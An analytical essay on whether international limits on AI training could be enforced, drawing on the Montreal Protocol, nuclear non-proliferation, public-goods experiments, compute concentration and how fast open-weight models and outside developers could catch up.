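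"Enforcement" is also a loose category. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can recommend collective measures against a violator and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council. These powers did not stop Syria's gas attacks. The review also excluded bilateral agreements, so its results do not cover SALT or the INF Treaty, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

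Trade agreements differ from human rights treaties partly because they are reciprocal. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange concessions, while parties to human rights treaties do not. A country can raise tariffs against a partner that cheats, but it cannot punish torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. A limit on AI training is closer to a trade agreement, because each side can respond to cheating by resuming its own training.

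### How the ozone treaty works

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the strongest example of states enforcing an environmental rule without a higher authority. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and the parties have phased out about 98 per cent of the substances on the original lists.

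Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the parties stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and in 1993 they stopped selling to them. They also banned imports of outsiders' car air conditioners, refrigerators and some other goods containing CFCs. Each new member made staying out more expensive, because the outsiders lost another market. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. The parties rarely had to apply the restrictions, because nearly every country joined.

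Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay the poorer countries' additional costs. Donors planned to contribute $160 million over three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

Cutting CFCs was also cheap. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times its costs. On the same estimates, the country would have gained by cutting its own use even if nobody else had. Downs and colleagues therefore class the treaty as shallow and note that most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. This is a good objection to treating the 1987 version as proof that penalties work, but it is weaker against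 the later versions, which replaced a plan to halve CFC use with a complete phase-out.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have dealt with breaches mostly by working with the country at fault, backed by some pressure. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties tied aid to a phase-out plan and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and richer countries helped pay to close its factories by the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again without any trade penalty against China.

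| What helped the ozone treaty | Would a limit on AI training have it? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders lost supplies and customers | Partly. Chip suppliers could put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, and China is building its own industry |
| A fund paid poorer countries' costs | Not yet. Access to chips or models might serve the same purpose |
| Companies had cheap substitutes | Only a little. Existing and specialised models meet many needs, but not a government's wish for a more capable one |
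| The largest economy gained even by acting alone | Only if its government thought the danger was very high |
| Scientists could detect breaches in the atmosphere | No. A hidden training run leaves no trace in other countries' air |

The trade restrictions would be the easiest of these to copy. The most serious gap is the lack of a substitute for more capable AI, because a government that gives it up loses much of the technology's value.

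### Experiments with a danger line

Historical records cannot show how the same states would have behaved under different rules, but laboratory experiments can test this on a small scale. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups that had to work together to avoid a catastrophe. When groups knew the threshold that would trigger the catastrophe, nearly all of them cooperated, even if they did not know how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

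In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about how many chips a group had to buy to avoid a loss. Each of the ten players in a group had €20 at stake and another €11 to buy chips, up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Players could announce proposals and pledges before buying, but these were not binding.

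Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and each player plans to buy 15. A player who bought none would save €6 but lose more than €15, so the plan is self-enforcing.

Now suppose the required number could be anything from 100 to 200. Buying one fewer €1 chip saves a player 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents, so the player does better not to buy the chip. In general, if the range is *w* chips wide, the expected loss is 15/*w* euros, so buying the last chip is worthwhile only if *w* is less than about 16. The results fit this prediction.

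| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Expected loss from buying one fewer chip | Saving | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | €0.95 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | €0.95 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | €0.95 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | €0.95 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | €0.95 | 0% |

Each row covers only ten groups, so the percentages are rough. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar game in which every group that knew the threshold succeeded.

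In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game would help groups avoid a collective loss. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players decided how much to pay into a common account. If the total fell short of a threshold, they lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Others learned after five rounds that it was between $108 and $132. This warning increased cooperation. The warned groups also missed the threshold less often, though the difference was not statistically reliable. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, did not have the same effect on cooperation.

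Hurlstone and colleagues also describe a game with a known threshold in which three players in each group were richer than the others. Non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of reaching it, because the rich players could signal that they would pay more and the poor players trusted them. Talking can therefore help unequal parties, at least when everyone knows the target.

### Punishment by equals

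In "The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions" (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose a group with penalties. In each of 30 rounds, 84 students in Germany chose between two groups and then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into their group's common pool. The experimenters increased the pool by 60 per cent and divided it equally among the members. In one group, members could also pay one token to reduce another member's tokens by three or increase them by one.

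At first, only about a third of the students chose the group with penalties. By the end, more than 90 per cent had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had. Contributions in the other group fell almost to zero. The students had no superior to decide whom to punish, but the experimenters enforced every penalty and gave its target no direct way to retaliate.

Peer punishment is much less effective when those punished can retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis let players hit back at their punishers in a 2008 experiment, players punished less and cooperated less. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world, and in some of them players often punished people who had contributed generously. Peer punishment works best when the punisher loses little, it falls on those who failed to cooperate, and it does not start a feud, but a sanction on a superpower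 may meet none of these conditions.

Experiments with students playing for small sums can show whether a change in incentives moves people in the direction that theory predicts, but not how often governments would succeed, so the 40 per cent in the table is not a forecast for any treaty. Unlike the students, governments have spies, years to negotiate and rivals at home, and their mistakes can kill people. Experienced negotiators may also hold out for better terms than students do. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 senior people from American politics and business play a game about dividing money, and found that these players rejected low offers more often than students usually do.

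War games are closer to the subject but have weaker controls. In "Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players repeatedly made international agreements but had recurring trouble keeping them robust. The review draws on the experience of the people who ran the sessions. They did not randomly assign different treaty rules, so the review cannot show which rules would have worked better.

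### An unknown line and a large prize

AI developers do not know how much training would make a system dangerous, or whether the amount of training is the right thing to measure. By analogy with the experiments, each government would be tempted to go a little further, because one more step would probably not cause a disaster.

The size of the disaster also matters. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would make restraint worthwhile even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. But if the saving from buying one fewer chip were also ten times larger, restraint would no longer be worthwhile. A government that expected uncontrolled AI to kill everyone might therefore stop well short of the threshold, while one that expected to gain a decisive advantage just before the threshold might keep going.

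A treaty can replace the unknown threshold with a known limit, such as a cap on compute. But breaking a legal limit carries no automatic natural penalty, so other states have to impose one. Barrett's advice on climate, quoted by Science 2.0, was to try trade restrictions or technology standards instead of relying on fear of a threshold. The AI equivalents are chip controls and required security features.

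A frightening incident could also help. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments jointly shutting down a dangerous AI system and treating it as a warning of worse to come. The experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues suggests that such a warning would help more if investigators could show which abilities had made the system dangerous and how much training had produced them.

The remaining difficulty is making the penalty large enough. Downs and colleagues stress that it must harm the cheat at least as much as cheating helped, though it need not match the offence. Losing access to chips or export markets might outweigh a few months' advantage in commercial AI, but it is unlikely to outweigh permanent military superiority. Against a superpower, the most credible response is for the other side to resume its own training, but this only works if there is still time to catch up.

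Gan finds that a voluntary pause between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheating country would need for a decisive advantage is long enough. Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. AI at that level might do much of the research itself, so the required lead could be short.

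A shallower agreement would be easier to enforce. Suppose both countries adopted Amodei's proposed wait between models, at its maximum of 90 days. A country that skipped one wait would gain about three months, and its rival could respond by dropping its own wait. The two governments could probably enforce this agreement as long as a rival could make up three months' progress.

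## How many states must take part?

If the United States and China were the only countries to wait 90 days between models, every other country would gain 90 days on both. Whether that matters depends on how far behind the other countries are, and on whether one country that ignores a rule can undo the restraint of the rest.

### How efforts add up

Economists traditionally assumed that a shared benefit was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases, in which the benefit can depend on only the smallest contribution or only the largest. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, used similar distinctions for global problems. If three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the benefit is 16 when efforts add up, 2 when the smallest decides it, and 9 when the largest does.

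| What decides the result | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 16 | Slowing climate change |
| The weakest member | 2 | Eradicating polio |
| The single best effort | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |

One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Polio, by contrast, can return from any country that still has it. After the Nigerian state of Kano suspended vaccination in 2003, the virus spread to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

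States have the least reason to free-ride when the result depends on whichever state does the least, because no other state can make up the shortfall. They have the most reason when the best effort by any one state is enough, because the others can rely on it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

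A rule that depends on its weakest member therefore often poses an assurance problem, which gets harder to solve as more states take part. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a limit for a year, independently of the others. The chance that every state keeps it is about 90 per cent for two states, about 60 per cent for ten, and about one in 20,000 for all 193 members of the UN.

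Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared groups whose contributions were added together with groups whose outcome depended on the lowest contribution. Not knowing the threshold did more damage in the second kind, where others could not make up for one person's low contribution. A limit on AI training would combine an unknown threshold with dependence on the state that contributes least.

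The five kinds of AI rule need different numbers of states.

| Kind of rule | What decides the result | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | Total effort, because each state knows most about its own incidents | The two rivals first, then any country with capable developers |
| Common testing methods | The best effort for designing a test, total effort for applying it | One good institute to design it, then the large markets |
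| Limits on military use | Mostly total effort, with large armies counting for more | The main military powers, and all nine nuclear-armed states for rules on nuclear command |
| Controls on the spread of chips and models | The weakest member for models, something nearer total effort for chips | Every country that could publish a dangerous model, and the countries that make or pass on chips |
| Limits on training more capable systems | The weakest member | Every country that could reach the dangerous level |

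A country that leaks chips can pass on only as many as it has, while one published model can supply the whole world. According to *The Closing Window*, the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An agreement to limit training needs only the states that could train a dangerous system. A country without a large stock of chips cannot break the limit, whether or not it has signed. The number of states that must take part is therefore small now and will grow as training gets cheaper. Every state able to build such a system must take part if a single uncontrolled one could cause a global catastrophe. But if the United States and China mainly fear each other's military advantage, they could tolerate a third country outside the agreement that stayed a year behind.

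### Where frontier AI is made

By most measures, the United States and China are far ahead of other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are close to the UN panel's estimate for the largest supercomputers. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

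Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. American law can apply to these companies' data centres abroad, so a limit that the United States imposed on them would also cover much of the hardware in countries that had not joined any agreement.

Chip production depends on even fewer companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). ASML still has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Even across all types of lithography machine, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five a year and ASML's at 130.

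China has announced progress on EUV, but it is at an early stage. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of an EUV machine. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. One thought the announcement might be meant partly to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless.

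Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because China lacks advanced memory and lithography. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

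These shares can understate China's importance. A country matters to a training limit if it has enough chips for one dangerous run. *The Closing Window* puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but that is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. China's small share of the world's compute is therefore no reason to leave it out of a limit.

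### How quickly others follow

The strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers such as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek. Estimates of how far these models trail the best American ones range from four to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months in overall ability since January 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on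 public ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can train on public questions.

The lag may also grow again. Two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match it.

Following the leaders in AI is getting much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The 60-fold figure mentioned earlier comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×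 per Year*.

### How long a limit among a few would hold

The leading open models are Chinese, and their lag fits Scher and colleagues' estimate that China would catch up about six months into an American pause. We can infer much less from it about a limit that China also kept.

For a limit between the two countries, consider the best-equipped developer elsewhere. Suppose both countries freeze training, and their best models took *G* times as much compute as this developer has. Each year the compute needed for such a model falls by a factor *a*, and the developer's own compute grows by a factor *g*. It can match the frozen models after *t* years, where

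(*a* × *g*)ᵗ = *G*, or *t* = log *G* / log(*a* × *g*).

If the frozen models took 100,000 H100s and the outsider has 10,000, *G* is 10. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, which gives a rough value for *g* if outsiders can keep buying chips. If the suppliers cut them off, *g* is 1. The lowest value of *a* in the table allows for slower progress after American and Chinese developers, who do much of the research, stop.

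| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*a*) | Time to catch up if outsiders can buy chips | Time to catch up if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | 14 months | 25 months |
| 10 times | 9 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 7 months |

Excluding the highest estimate of progress, a limit between only two states would hold for an estimated nine to 18 months before someone else could match the frozen models, or one to three years with the chip suppliers' help. If the gap in compute were a hundredfold instead of tenfold, every figure in the table would double, bringing the first column close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect. Once someone else matched the frozen models, Washington and Beijing would start to fall behind and have a growing reason to resume development.

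A lower limit on compute would also leave more time before an outsider could build a dangerous model. If the two countries stopped at a tenth of the compute that such a model would take, an outsider that caught up with them would still need another tenfold increase, which doubles the time again. Stopping early could therefore help as much as recruiting more states.

The second column would need the cooperation of about six governments, which are the two superpowers, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Most of them already coordinate on supply chains through Pax Silica. China would also have to hold back its own chips, because Huawei's 2026 output, though small compared with Nvidia's, would be enough for eight clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

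Even six governments could not close every route for smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Some probably came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. So a country with no frontier developer can still matter a great deal because chips pass through it.

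Suppliers' leverage also depends on buyers wanting their product. Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while China tried to build its own chip industry, Reuters reported.

A limit that held for much longer would have to slow research as well as sales. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". It warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Both problems are reasons to bring in more countries early. However, few people can yet advance the frontier of AI research, so a secret programme that hired many of them might attract attention.

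### What slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. A treaty that nearly every state has joined, a smaller group of supplier states and pressure from the superpowers all helped limit the spread. Because these efforts involved different numbers of states, nuclear weapons are a useful test of how many states must take part for a rule to work.

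The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It allows the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, and forbids its other members to acquire any. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that never joined. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty worked for over two decades without two of the five powers it favoured.

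Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016) that the treaty's members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after a statistical adjustment for the tendency of states uninterested in such weapons to join. No adjustment can completely remove this problem, which von Stein raised about treaties in general.

Other scholars give more credit to the superpowers. In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), Coe and Vaynman argued that Washington and Moscow in effect colluded to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else, including their own allies. In "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions looked ineffective because observers counted only the cases where Washington had to impose them. The threat of sanctions had already deterred most countries that depended on the United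 States. In 1976, for example, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials put the two countries' alliance in question.

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes worked together directly. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the United States, several governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. It still built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

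The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. The group included France, which had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it covered an important supplier that the larger agreement did not. It now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it makes decisions by consensus.

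The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early rules covered equipment made specially for nuclear use but not ordinary industrial goods that could serve the same purpose. Iraq bought many of these goods from European companies, and the group added them to its rules only in 1992. Pakistan had also bought parts in Europe, and the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition for trade, largely because the United States wanted it to.

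The group's effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure, because Washington applied much of that pressure through the group. Eliza Gheorghe's "Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market" (2019) does at least explain why a suppliers' club should help. When suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against each other and obtain more dangerous technology. Great powers can prevent this, but less effectively when their rivalry is intense. That is discouraging for AI, because the United States and China compete to supply other countries.

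Four countries have built nuclear weapons since the treaty opened: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Israel probably did so shortly before. Of the five, only North Korea was a member at the time. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke their obligations while they were members, and none of them has tested a bomb, though the treaty alone did not stop them. Iraq's programme ended after the 1991 war, Libya gave up its own under a 2003 deal, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025.

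This is a good record for nuclear weapons because the world can survive a tenth nuclear power. Each new one adds to the danger, so safety depends more on states' combined efforts than on the weakest member. If a single uncontrolled AI could end civilisation, four failures in six decades would be far too many. Nuclear suppliers also had decades to close the gaps in their rules, because the cost of a bomb never fell by a factor of three or more each year.

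### What outsiders would want

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in 1967. Other governments accepted it only after strengthening the right to peaceful nuclear technology, adding a promise to negotiate on disarmament, and replacing the treaty's unlimited duration with a first term of 25 years. West Germany and Japan still did not ratify it until the mid-1970s, and India refused to join because the treaty discriminated between states. Most other states did accept rules that two superpowers had drafted, but they had time to bargain and often wanted protection from one of the two.

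Many states without nuclear weapons later felt cheated, because the members made the treaty permanent in 1995 and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The dissatisfied states stayed in the older treaty, so it has survived, but they may be harder to persuade the next time great powers ask them to accept a lasting disadvantage.

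An AI limit could be fairer than the nuclear treaty, which lets some states keep their weapons. If nobody has built a superintelligence, the United States and China can accept the same ban as everyone else. But the two countries would still have most of the chips and the best existing models. Other states would probably ask for access to both, inspections of American and Chinese laboratories, and a date on which members could renegotiate the limit.

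Some forms of access put the limit at more risk than others. Fuhrmann found in "Spreading Temptation" (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, though Miller later questioned how strong the link was. Chips pose the same risk more directly, since the hardware that runs a hospital's AI can also help to train a new model. Letting other countries use models over the internet would be safer, but it would leave them dependent on a supplier that could cut them off. They might want guaranteed service, perhaps from both superpowers, so that neither alone could threaten them.

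The promise of access may also be worth less than it was in 1968, when it covered nuclear reactors, because countries can already download AI models several months behind the frontier. In AISI's longer hacking tests, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 at about $46 an attempt, compared with $85 for Opus. A government with a model like that has less reason to make concessions for access to a better one, unless it badly needs something only the better one can do.

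Countries that host large data centres or lie on smuggling routes could ask for the most in return for taking part, because a limit would fail sooner without them. The poorest countries could ask for the least, although they may need the technology more. They had the same formal rights as other countries under the nuclear treaty, but many could never afford a reactor.
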